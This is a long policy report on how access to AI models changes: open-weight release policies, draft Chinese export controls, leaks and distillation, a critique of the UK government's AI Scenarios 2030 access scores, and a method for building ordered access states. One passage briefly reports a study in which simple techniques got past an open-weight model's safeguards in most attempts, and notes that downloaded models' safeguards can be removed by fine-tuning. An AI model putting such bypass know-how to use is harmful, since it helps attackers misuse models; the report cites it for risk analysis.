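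Within days of the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders, according to the American legal publication Lawfare, which considers the timing deliberate. Z.ai must have trained most or all of the model before the order, so the order could explain only the timing of the release and the advertising.

Wrongly publishing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it for a month, because publication can't be undone. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from an American security think tank, warns that some decisions may be wrong because reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities are lacking. Developers therefore have a reason to wait when the evidence is thin. But waiting also holds back defenders, who need capable models to prepare with, and Thinking Machines Lab warns that slow stages would make what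 defenders learn obsolete.

### How a regime of open release can end

An access regime is the set of levels at which near-frontier capability is available at a given time, to whom, and after what delay. A regime of open release can end even though published weights are permanent, because developers can withhold their next models. The existing open-weight models would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. Suppose the last open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when it is released, and scenario writers count anything within a year as near-frontier. If nobody publishes another and the frontier keeps advancing, the regime ends eight months after that model's release.

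The regime stays open as long as at least one developer publishes near-frontier weights. Whether it does depends more on the number of independent decision-makers than on the number of companies. Suppose five developers could publish such a model, and each has a 50% chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the probability that all five withhold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If three of them are in a country whose government decides for all three, also with a 50% chance of withholding, only three independent decisions remain and the probability rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%. If a single decision binds all five, it is 50%.

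Individual developers do change their access policies. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of their successor, Muse Spark, when it launched in April 2026. In August, Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the company released an open-weight version of Muse Spark on 15 October.

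This version, Muse Spark Open, differs from the model that Meta had been hosting. عرب 48's Arabic report *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training suited to use outside Meta's services. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta also said the model had met release criteria derived from its safety framework. The stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's API.

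Meta thus resumed publishing weights but withheld the weights of its best models. In Meta's results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, which was already downloadable. The release therefore did not raise the best open-weight score on that test, though Muse Spark Open did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools.

OpenAI took much longer to return to open weights. According to State of AI, an industry review, the gpt-oss models of August 2025 were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, almost six years earlier. Neither company could end the open-weight regime by closing its own models while others kept publishing theirs.

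DeepSeek set out in advance when it would stop publishing. In December 2026 it released a summary of its policy on systemic risks. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes three tiers:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- L2: the model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must check it against certain red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval before release. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
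- L3: the model reaches or exceeds the global frontier. DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can demonstrate and record a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

The tiers depend on what other developers do. If competitors publish stronger models, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without changing. If an open-weight model reaches the global frontier, L2 disappears, because every model is then either weaker than the strongest open-weight model or level with the frontier.

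In the slowdown that Dickson worried about, DeepSeek's policy would allow it to close most of the gap but would normally forbid it to publish the model that caught up. The policy is weaker than a legal ban because DeepSeek classifies its own models and judges the safety margin itself.

### The Chinese government's draft controls

A government can restrict several developers at once, and in 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. In July, CNAS cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, up to and including a bar on public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government was moving towards letting developers release basic models freely, requiring security reviews for frontier models,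 and restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require a licence. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the rules were still open for comment. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that introduced registration at the draft stage, and believes the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

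Accounts differ on which AI models would need a licence. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a frontier model would need one if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or appeared in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard. Colville lists training on "important data", which could threaten security or the economy if leaked, as a separate ground for a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead links important data to the parameter threshold, and names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. More models will cross a fixed parameter threshold as they grow, and Alibaba plans some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The top-ten threshold will shift as competing models improve.

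The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, so it would apply to future releases but not to published weights. For exports involving open-source AI, the government promises simpler procedures such as automatic licensing. Colville's main question is whether these licences will be a formality or a new means of control. Some models would face an outright ban, including those with a high success rate at generating and running malicious code or replicating themselves.

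In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interprets the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Such interpretations call for caution. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, yet open releases had continued. After the draft, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. By December, open release in China was subject to new conditions but had not ended.

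Even without new rules, the reasons for publishing could also weaken. Cheung and Wang think China supports open weights partly to compensate for a shortage of computing power, and that shortage might not last. ChinaTalk argues that openness has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world but cost them revenue. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) were unsure whether these companies could turn widespread use into a lasting business, and saw no guarantee that the state would keep supporting them. A company under pressure from investors could withhold its next model even if the government wanted it published.

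### Leaks, theft and distillation

Access can also change against the developer's wishes when a model's weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did. Stability AI had intended to publish them anyway, so the leak only made them public sooner. A leak of a model that its developer meant to keep private would have a greater effect, because the model would go straight from closed to downloadable.

Theft does not change public access if the thief keeps the weights private. In a position statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. Like that model, a stolen model used in secret would not appear in data on public releases. Anthropic also quotes a warning by US Vice President Vance that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, but this does not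 establish that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no confirmed case, so scenario writers who include theft should treat it as a possibility with no documented rate.

Distillation can spread a model's capability without changing the model's own access level. If a company trains a new model on a closed model's answers and publishes the new model's weights, some of the original's capability becomes downloadable. This shortens the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, even though nobody has released or stolen the original weights. API access makes distillation easier because a program can collect answers in bulk, so a developer that opens an API may give up some control over the model's capability while keeping its weights. Replication, as with GPT-2, also spreads capability, but it can start from a published description.

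Companies disagree about when distillation is legitimate. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it a few days later. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), likens open-weight models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the signatories rejected the claim that Moonshot had based its Kimi model on stolen material. They asked policymakers to distinguish distillation from unlawful misappropriation, and to address misappropriation through specific legal and commercial measures.

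Distillation has uncontroversial uses. DeepSeek, for instance, trained small models to imitate one of its own larger ones. The signatories have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Meta publishes such models. OpenAI's signature carries more weight because competitors could distil its closed models. None of this establishes how Moonshot trained Kimi, but a scenario set can be written without knowing. If distillation works, it shortens the lag whether or not it is lawful. The law affects how often companies do it and whether they publish the results.

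### Possible moves and their early signs

The table separates changes to a single model from changes to the access regime. An outsider could observe the early signs, but none is conclusive.

| Subject | Move | Possible? | Usual cause | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | From closed to hosted or API access | Yes | The developer finishes testing and wants users | Access for selected partners |
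| One model | From API access to downloadable weights | Yes | A planned stage, competition, or new evidence on safety | A promised date, as with Mistral Large 4 |
| One model | From API access back to closed | Yes | A government order, a discovered flaw, or retirement | New licence requirements; warnings to customers |
| One model | From downloadable weights to fully open | Yes | The developer decides to share its data and code | Publication of some training data or code |
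| One model | From downloadable weights back to API access or closed | No, once others have copies | Developers may try after finding a serious flaw | Removal of the official download, while copies remain |
| One model | From closed or API access to downloadable weights by a leak | Yes | A recipient or insider shares the files, or an intruder publishes them | Unofficial copies online |
| World | Open weights stop being available near the frontier | Yes | Developers withhold new models, or governments restrict them | Best models stay API-only; the lag exceeds its previous peaks |
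| World | Open weights return to near the frontier | Yes | One capable developer publishes, or the frontier slows | A developer publishes smaller or older models first |
| World | The best downloadable capability falls | No, as long as copies survive | None | None |
| World | Near-frontier models become available only to approved users | Yes | Fear of misuse, or export controls | Separate public and restricted versions of new models |
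| World | Closed capability spreads without release of the original weights | Yes | Distillation or replication | Open models improve suddenly; providers tighten limits on bulk queries |

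## How the UK government's AI Scenarios 2030 scored model access

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of AI scenarios for British policymakers, and it gave each scenario in both sets a single number for access. It built the first set quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and published the second in June 2026. Both sets look ahead to 2030 and leave out any new British government policy, so that officials can test their own ideas against them.

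### Controlled or open access in 2023

According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), analysts built the first set of scenarios from 27 uncertainties, which they sorted into five groups: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; and geopolitics. They gave each group two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting.

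The two extremes for access were "controlled" and "open". Under controlled access, large technology companies own most systems and offer them through APIs. Each model needs a lot of investment and computing power, and data, chips and algorithms are hard to get. Under open access, start-ups and open-source developers play a larger part, and more people run models locally. Each model needs less money and computing power, and these inputs are plentiful.

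AI Scenarios 2030 used a single axis for access to finished models and the conditions for making them. Llama 3.1 405B fits neither end of that axis, because a very large company spent heavily to train it and then let anyone download it.

GO-Science called its two-ended axes "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to narrow down the scenarios before putting the detail back. It then scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. It used four of the five values for capability but only the extremes for access, giving three scenarios a 1 and two a 5.

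The two scenarios that scored 5 present the authorities with different problems. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents, and the big laboratories need a few weeks to catch up. The authorities in this scenario face an extremely capable model that anyone can obtain. In "AI 'Wild West'", big laboratories, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states all supply moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the number and variety of systems.

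### The ends of the 2026 scale

For the second set, the Government Office for Science renamed the uncertainty "Distribution and model access" and moved constraints on data and computing power to the capability axis. It also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, which brought the total to six. The new access scale still combines four things:

| Part of the scale | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
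|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | A few companies and countries have a monopoly | Many companies and countries compete |
| Open against closed weights | Closed models are far better | Both are similarly capable |
| Price | High costs limit public access | Everyone can afford frontier systems |
| Public access | Developers contain their releases | Everyone can use frontier systems |

Scores of 1 and 5 mark the extremes that the Government Office for Science considers plausible for 2030, rather than total secrecy and every model being free to download.

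Scores 2, 3 and 4 are undefined. Even if each of the four parts could only be low or high, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. The two defined scores cover one profile each, and the other 14 have to share three scores with no rule for assigning them. An analyst can easily score a world in which all four parts move together, but the scale gives no guidance for one in which many companies compete at the frontier and none publishes weights.

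### The evidence for each part

In an annex reviewing the evidence for the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science finds that a few American companies dominate frontier AI development, alongside China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It regards the Chinese companies as effectively public-private partnerships. The leading companies compete fiercely, but nearly all depend on Nvidia, which has 92% of the market for graphics processors.

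The price per token is falling significantly, but the best systems could become much more expensive as development costs rise and organisations come to depend on them. Public access is also uncertain because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. They could take over decisions about access by partnering with developers or nationalising them.

For open weights, the annex uses a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that an equally capable open model appears about three months after a closed one. Most estimates from 2026 are longer, at up to seven months. The Government Office for Science says three months still matters in a race between developers but "for societal adoption is almost nothing". A policy team concerned with military competition and one concerned with small businesses could therefore agree on the lag but reasonably want different scores.

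The annex also covers capital, which is not in the description of either end of the scale. The largest training runs will probably cost more than $1 billion each by 2027, so capital affects how many developers can compete. Outside funding for AI companies rose by 40% in 2024 and by more than 200% in 2025.

### The five scenarios and their access scores

The narratives contain much more detail about access than the scores do.

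| Scenario | Score | Leading developers | Open against closed weights | Price | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | The US has a narrow lead, and China is increasingly competitive | The gap has narrowed | Competition makes AI widely affordable | No specific limit mentioned |
| Open Frontier | 5 | A range of American, European and Chinese providers | The gap has narrowed significantly | Affordable | Scarce computing power limits use of closed systems |
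| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several American companies | The gap has partly narrowed | Not mentioned | Scarce computing power limits use of the most capable systems |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two American companies | Open weights are about 18 months behind | Affordable for most uses; very expensive for some research | Most users rely on the leading systems |
| Take-Off | 2 | An American public-private partnership, with China's nationalised sector close behind | Notable developers have stopped publishing weights | Relatively affordable | The public is about six months behind the frontier |

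The Government Office for Science limited each narrative to the most pressing issues and warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, so a gap in the table does not show that the scenario lacks that feature.

The Open Frontier scenario gets the top score of 5, although it doesn't fully meet the definition of a 5. Closed systems still drive the most advanced research, and someone who needs the very best system may be unable to get it. Many businesses choose open-weight models, which are good enough for most purposes, because they are cheaper and need less computing power.

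### A lower score despite wider public access

Transformation Economy and Take-Off score only one point apart, but the public gets the best models on very different terms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and sell to almost everyone, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. In Take-Off, the US government has exclusive use of the best systems at first. Several months later, it gives limited access to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The public has to wait several more months.

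Take-Off nevertheless has the higher score. It meets three of the four conditions for a score of 1: very few organisations control development, open weights have fallen further behind, and releases are contained. It misses the fourth because its prices are too low. Transformation Economy clearly meets the first two conditions, but its prices are mostly low too, and the narrative includes no general restriction on releases, although some countries' continued access depends on their geopolitical alignment. In the outlook to 2040, the US could nationalise its leading companies and restrict access to their systems, which suggests that it has not done so by 2030.

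The Government Office for Science does not explain the order. The reason may be that China is close behind the US in Take-Off, while in Transformation Economy some Chinese and American competitors have already collapsed. An analyst who cares most about how many countries have frontier AI could defend the scores, but one who cares most about what the public can use would reverse them.

The 18-month lag is for open weights, while Take-Off's six-month lag is the delay before the public can use the leading systems at all. The Take-Off narrative gives no figure for open weights, so the shorter lag is not evidence that Take-Off is more open.

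The shorter delay in Take-Off may matter more, because AI advances much faster in that scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every six months in Transformation Economy and every month in Take-Off. The 18-month delay in Transformation Economy is then three doublings, so frontier models can handle tasks 2³ = 8 times as long as open-weight models can. The six-month delay in Take-Off is six doublings, which makes the ratio 2⁶ = 64.

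The difference in access would change British policy. In Transformation Economy, a hospital can buy the best diagnostic model, although the profits go abroad and the hospital depends on one of two foreign suppliers. In Take-Off, the hospital has to wait for that model, but the British government might get limited access months earlier through the Five Eyes. A plan for Take-Off would therefore need to settle whether hospitals can share that access.

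Security officials would also have different priorities. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models significantly help attackers, so officials must prepare for misuse of models that anyone can download. In Take-Off, developers have stopped publishing weights, partly to prevent misuse, and officials worry more that terrorists might obtain the underlying technology. Older open-weight models are still highly capable, and nobody can recall them.

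### Two routes to a score of 3

Slow Burn and Augmented Growth have the same access score for different reasons. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and a fall in the AI market wipes out many start-ups. The surviving frontier developers concentrate on turning existing models into products and compete on price. The gap between open and closed models narrows, and China's manufacturing and energy capacity becomes a greater advantage.

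In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI progress continues at its current pace and several American companies lead, though open-weight models partly close the gap. Demand for AI has outgrown data centres and electricity grids, so organisations have to choose where to use the most capable systems.

A programme to build public data centres would therefore have different effects in the two scenarios. It could ease a shortage in Augmented Growth. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science specifies that computing power does not hold back adoption, whether businesses host models themselves or use the cloud. The main obstacles are unreliable systems, legal liability, public opposition and organisations that are slow to adapt. An official who saw only the two scores would have no reason to expect this difference.

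Slow Burn's access score is uncertain. An annex on changes since the first edition gives it as 2, up from 1 in the scenario it replaced, "AI Disappoints", but the narrative gives it as 3 in both the web and PDF versions. One of these must be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft, but there is no definition of either 2 or 3 to check them against. If 2 is correct, Slow Burn ties with Take-Off, although Slow Burn's narrative doesn't describe the best systems as reserved for governments.

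### No scenario with advanced AI and open access

The second edition also dropped the combination of open access and more capable AI. In 2023, the two scenarios with open access had capability scores of 5 and 3. In the 2026 set, no scenario with a capability score above 1 has an access score above 3. The Government Office for Science turned "AI 'Wild West'" into Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1. It merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" because both dealt with AI that does not act as intended. The resulting scenario, Take-Off, keeps that theme but not the powerful open-source agents.

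The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) expects highly capable AI would probably need vast amounts of data and computing power, which would give large companies more control. If the most advanced models improved more slowly, open-weight developers could catch up more easily. The experts consulted for the first edition made the same connection, but GO-Science still included a scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which a new design needs less computing power.

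The 2026 annex also contains evidence against the assumption that more capable AI will come with more restricted access, since the gap between open and closed models has narrowed despite rapid progress. If this continued until 2030, the world could have both capable AI and open access. None of the scenarios covers that future, so officials who want to test a policy against it would have to write their own.

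The most powerful downloadable models in AI Scenarios 2030 could belong to Transformation Economy, which has the lowest access score (1), rather than to Open Frontier, which scores 5. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029 onwards. With a lag of 18 months, the best open-weight models in December 2030 would match the frontier of June 2029, so they could do most of those tasks too. No system in Open Frontier can, because progress there slowed after 2028.

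The score compares open models with the frontier models in the same scenario. It therefore suits Kokotajlo's concern with relative capability, but it would mislead Dickson about how dangerous the open models are.

### What policy teams can do with a single score

In an afternoon workshop, a team can quickly compare the five scores and check that it has tested its policy under both concentrated and widely distributed AI. The 2026 scores are better for this than the 2023 scores because they take four values instead of two. A team can also use them to find assumptions in its plan. If the plan works only where access scores 3 or more, it probably depends on affordable suppliers or open weights, and the team can look for that dependence in the narratives.

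The score can be broad because the Government Office for Science wrote the scenarios for the whole of government and expects departments to adapt them. In its adaptation, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) assumed that AI would be highly capable and redefined access as the infrastructure and ability to use AI on a large scale, along with the dependencies this creates. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check the results.

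DHSC's adaptation suggests that the framework is a useful starting point, but that a department has to reinterpret the access score before using it. DHSC's definition concerns what the health service can deploy more than what developers release. DHSC also chose only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which score 3, 1 and 2 for access, because their AI is advanced. This left out Open Frontier, the only scenario in which open weights are close to the frontier and many countries compete, even though such a world would affect whether the health service should build or buy its systems.

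The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, does not score access in its five scenarios. It places them by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and covers open weights in the narratives. This keeps price and public access out of the measure of concentration, but a scenario's position then doesn't show whether its developers publish weights. Two dominant companies could publish everything or keep everything private, and development would be equally concentrated. Readers have to look for information about access in the text, as they do with the UK government's scenarios when the score is ambiguous.

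### Why the shape of a radar chart means little

The Government Office for Science presents each scenario's six scores as a radar chart. Each score is marked on one of six axes extending from a central point, and lines join the marks into a shaded polygon. The size and shape of the polygons, which people naturally compare, both depend on choices unrelated to the scenarios.

The axes are 60° apart, so each neighbouring pair of scores forms a triangle. Adding up the six triangles gives the area of the polygon:

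area = (√3 / 4) × (*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + *s*₃*s*₄ + *s*₄*s*₅ + *s*₅*s*₆ + *s*₆*s*₁)

With the axes in the order in which the Government Office for Science lists them, the printed scores give these areas:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11.3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16.5 |
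| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 33.3 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 23.4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 19.9 |

The order of the axes affects a polygon's area because the formula multiplies neighbouring scores. Transformation Economy has a larger polygon than Take-Off. But if capability and security swap places, with all scores unchanged, Take-Off's area rises to 25.1 and Transformation Economy's falls to 21.7, making Take-Off's polygon the larger of the two.

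The polygons' relative sizes also depend on the number at which scoring starts. The charts run from 0 to 5, but the lowest possible score is 1, so even a scenario with the lowest score on every scale would have a visible polygon. Augmented Growth's polygon is about three times the size of Slow Burn's, but it would be 6.5 times the size if the scores ran from 0 to 4. The two numberings are equally legitimate on an ordinal scale.

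A third choice is which end of each scale to call high. A large polygon looks like a good result, but a high score for displacement means that many people have lost their jobs. The written descriptions accompanying the charts mistakenly describe Slow Burn as especially weak in displacement, although it has the fewest job losses. If the axis measured jobs preserved instead, so that a 1 became a 5 and a 4 became a 2, Transformation Economy's polygon would be exactly the same size as Slow Burn's, rather than more than twice as large. The access axis has no good end, since the openness in Open Frontier brings both lower prices and more cyberattacks.

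Even the individual scores are hard to read from the charts. The written description of Slow Burn gives security as around 5 and displacement as just above 0, but the printed scores are 4 and 1. In the first edition, GO-Science used a separate slider for each uncertainty, which showed the same information without a shape to compare.

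## Building ordered access states and testing them against other drivers

On the British access scale, only the scores 1 and 5 have descriptions, so nobody can check whether Slow Burn deserves a 2 or a 3. A scenario team that builds its own access variable can avoid this problem by writing a rule for every state before it drafts any scenarios. It could work in six steps:

1. Name the decision that the scenarios will inform.
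2. Fix the date and the region, and define "near-frontier".
3. Choose the criterion that makes one state more open than another.
4. Write an inclusion rule for each state.
5. Check that every conceivable world fits exactly one state.
6. Have two people code the same cases separately, then compare their answers.

### A constructed example

In a fictional example, a national cybersecurity agency must decide in 2027 whether to require hospitals to install security fixes within 48 hours, starting at the end of 2030. Hospitals would have to replace old equipment to comply, so the rule would be expensive. Its value depends partly on which AI models attackers will have.

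The agency's scenario team sets the date at 31 December 2030. Its region is the whole world, because attackers can work from any country. A health ministry choosing diagnostic software would instead ask what its own hospitals can buy. The team measures capability on cybersecurity tasks. A model that people use through a website or API counts as near-frontier if the frontier first reached its level within the previous four months. For a model with downloadable weights, the limit is 24 months, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model and hospitals run a lot of old software that an older model can still attack.

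The team ranks worlds first by how recent the best downloadable capability is. If no weights are recent enough to count, it ranks the worlds by how many people can use near-frontier models. This method orders worlds that a general ranking leaves incomparable, but it treats recent weights as more important than even the widest access to a service.

That priority is defensible for this decision. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's model, so an independent repetition would be useful. But users of any downloaded model can also try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

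The inclusion rules take the form of questions, which the team asks in order until it gets a yes.

| Question | State if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can anyone download weights whose capability the frontier first reached within the last 12 months? | 5. Open weights, short lag |
| Can anyone download weights whose capability the frontier first reached within the last 24 months? | 4. Open weights, long lag |
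| Can the general public use a near-frontier model through a website or API? | 3. Public use without weights |
| Can approved users outside developers and governments use one? | 2. Approved users only |
| (Every answer so far is no) | 1. Developers and governments only |

The team stops at the first yes, so no world can get two states, and the last row covers any remaining world. Without the fixed order, the states would overlap. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) distinguishes lists whose values exclude one another from lists whose values can hold together. Access levels of individual models form a list of the second kind. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for research on encryption, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Approved users had Mythos 5.2. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets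 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher offering the public GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ordered questions assign a single state to a world with all these access levels.

The team should also try to invent worlds that the rules misclassify. Suppose progress almost stops in 2027. By the end of 2030, an open-weight model slightly weaker than the best one might match a level that the frontier reached 30 months earlier. The answer to the first two questions would then be no, even though attackers could download a model almost as good as the best one. The team therefore adds a clause that an open-weight model always counts as having a short lag if tests cannot reliably distinguish it from the best model.

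### Setting the thresholds and coding December 2026

The boundary between a short and a long lag should lie outside the range of current estimates. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that it had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the US tightens access to chips and American developers make distillation harder. A boundary of 12 months is above all these figures and suits the agency, which sets its budget once a year and could not normally react to a shorter lag in time. The outer limit of 24 months is more arbitrary and rests on the team's assumption that two budgets would let hospitals replace their most exposed systems.

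To code December 2026, the team starts with Epoch AI's October finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If no better open-weight model for such tasks appeared in the following weeks, the lag had grown to about eight or nine months by early December. On a general index, Raschka scores Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points on 3 December, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and puts the lag at 93 days. By both measurements, the world is in state 5, open weights after a short lag.

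Unreleased models that reached the same scores earlier could change this. On the general index, the true lag would exceed a year only if some laboratory had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level before 3 December 2025, about nine months before Anthropic released the first public model to match it. That is hard to believe. In cybersecurity, a private lead of three or four months would be enough, and the team cannot rule that out. The team could count only models tested by someone outside the developer towards the frontier. This would make the coding reproducible, but it would still miss whatever developers keep private.

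The two coders next apply the rules to several dates and to the British scenarios, without conferring.

| Case | Evidence on open weights | State |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity | 5 |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity | 5 |
| December 2026 | About 8 to 9 months behind in cybersecurity; 93 days on a general index | 5 |
| Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, 2030 | A narrower gap than before | 5 |
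| Transformation Economy, 2030 | About 18 months behind | 4 |
| Take-Off, 2030 | Notable developers no longer publish; no lag given | 5, 4 or 1 |

The coders would probably agree on every row except the last, Take-Off. In that scenario, the public is six months behind the frontier, which is too far to count as near-frontier, and governments reserve the best systems. The state is 1 if the last strong open-weight model is more than two years behind, but 4 or even 5 if developers stopped publishing only recently. The coders can settle the disagreement only by adding the date when publishing stopped, so the team's own narratives must include that date.

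All three dates are in the same state, so the team needs the fictional cases to test the rules for the other four. If it used only the dates, two coders could agree perfectly even if those rules were useless.

Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Augmented Growth share a state in the table, although the Government Office for Science scored them 3, 5 and 3. The British office's score includes price and the number of competing developers, which the agency's variable omits. If the decision depended on those factors, they would need their own variables.

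### Removing contradictions with morphological analysis

Once the states are fixed, the team has to determine which of them can occur with the states of other variables. Morphological analysis lists all the combinations and removes those that contain contradictions. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains why this is practical even for large tables. Experts only have to judge pairs of states, since one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it, and the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. If variable *i* has *v*ᵢ states, the number of pairs is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ over all pairs of variables. In Ritchey's main example, a model of how Swedish rescue services prepare for chemical accidents, five variables with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 states give 768 combinations but only 144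 pairs.

For each pair, the experts ask whether the two states can exist together. They do not ask which causes which, so one judgement covers both directions. Ritchey separates three reasons for excluding a pair:

- Logical: the two states contradict each other by definition. A Swedish plan for bomb shelters could not both give everyone the same quality of shelter and build only in the largest cities.
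- Empirical: experience of the world makes the pair impossible or very unlikely. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, for instance, though people can reduce the damage.
- Normative: the pair is possible but undesirable. The Swedish fire chiefs could have given specialised equipment to untrained crews, but considered it bad policy.

Normative exclusions, which rule out whatever ought not to happen, are useful when a team is designing its own policy. They are dangerous in scenarios about the outside world because they remove the futures the team most needs to prepare for.

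The agency's team adds two variables to access. Capability is "assisted" if the best models need an expert's help to break into a well-defended network, and "autonomous" if they can do it alone. Security is "contained" if hospitals usually fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and "uncontained" if they usually do not. The five access states, two capability states and two security states make 20 combinations, and 24 pairs of states from different variables (10 + 10 + 4).

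| Access state | Assisted | Autonomous | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers and governments only | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2. Approved users only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 3. Public use without weights | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 4. Open weights, long lag | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 5. Open weights, short lag | Possible | Excluded | Possible | Possible |

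The remaining four pairs, between capability and security, are all possible. Each exclusion removes two combinations, so 16 of the 20 survive.

Both exclusions are empirical and rest on assumptions that someone could reject. The team excludes state 1 with assisted AI because it assumes that developers would not give up the income from models that are safe enough to sell. It excludes state 5 with autonomous AI because it assumes that every developer able to publish such weights would withhold them. The second assumption already looks doubtful. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete working attacks without human help, and Z.ai published its weights anyway. Breaking into a well-defended network is harder, but the precedent is a reason to give this pair Ritchey's intermediate mark, which means possible but unlikely. Doing so leaves 18 combinations.

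The two excluded pairs are in opposite corners of the block formed by access and capability, a pattern Ritchey finds typical of ordered variables. The remaining pairs form a band from open access with weaker AI to closed access with stronger AI. This band reflects the same assumption that shapes the British set, that access is more closed when AI is stronger. The pattern would not be visible in the table if the states had no order.

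Sixteen survivors out of 20 is a large share. Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% survive in most models, but that many more survive in models of the distant future because experts can confidently exclude so little. Inexperienced teams often find contradictions everywhere, so he tells them to ask whether each pair of variables is directly connected. If access affects public trust only through security failures, the experts should judge access against security and security against trust, but not access against trust. Otherwise they count the same constraint twice and may remove possible futures.

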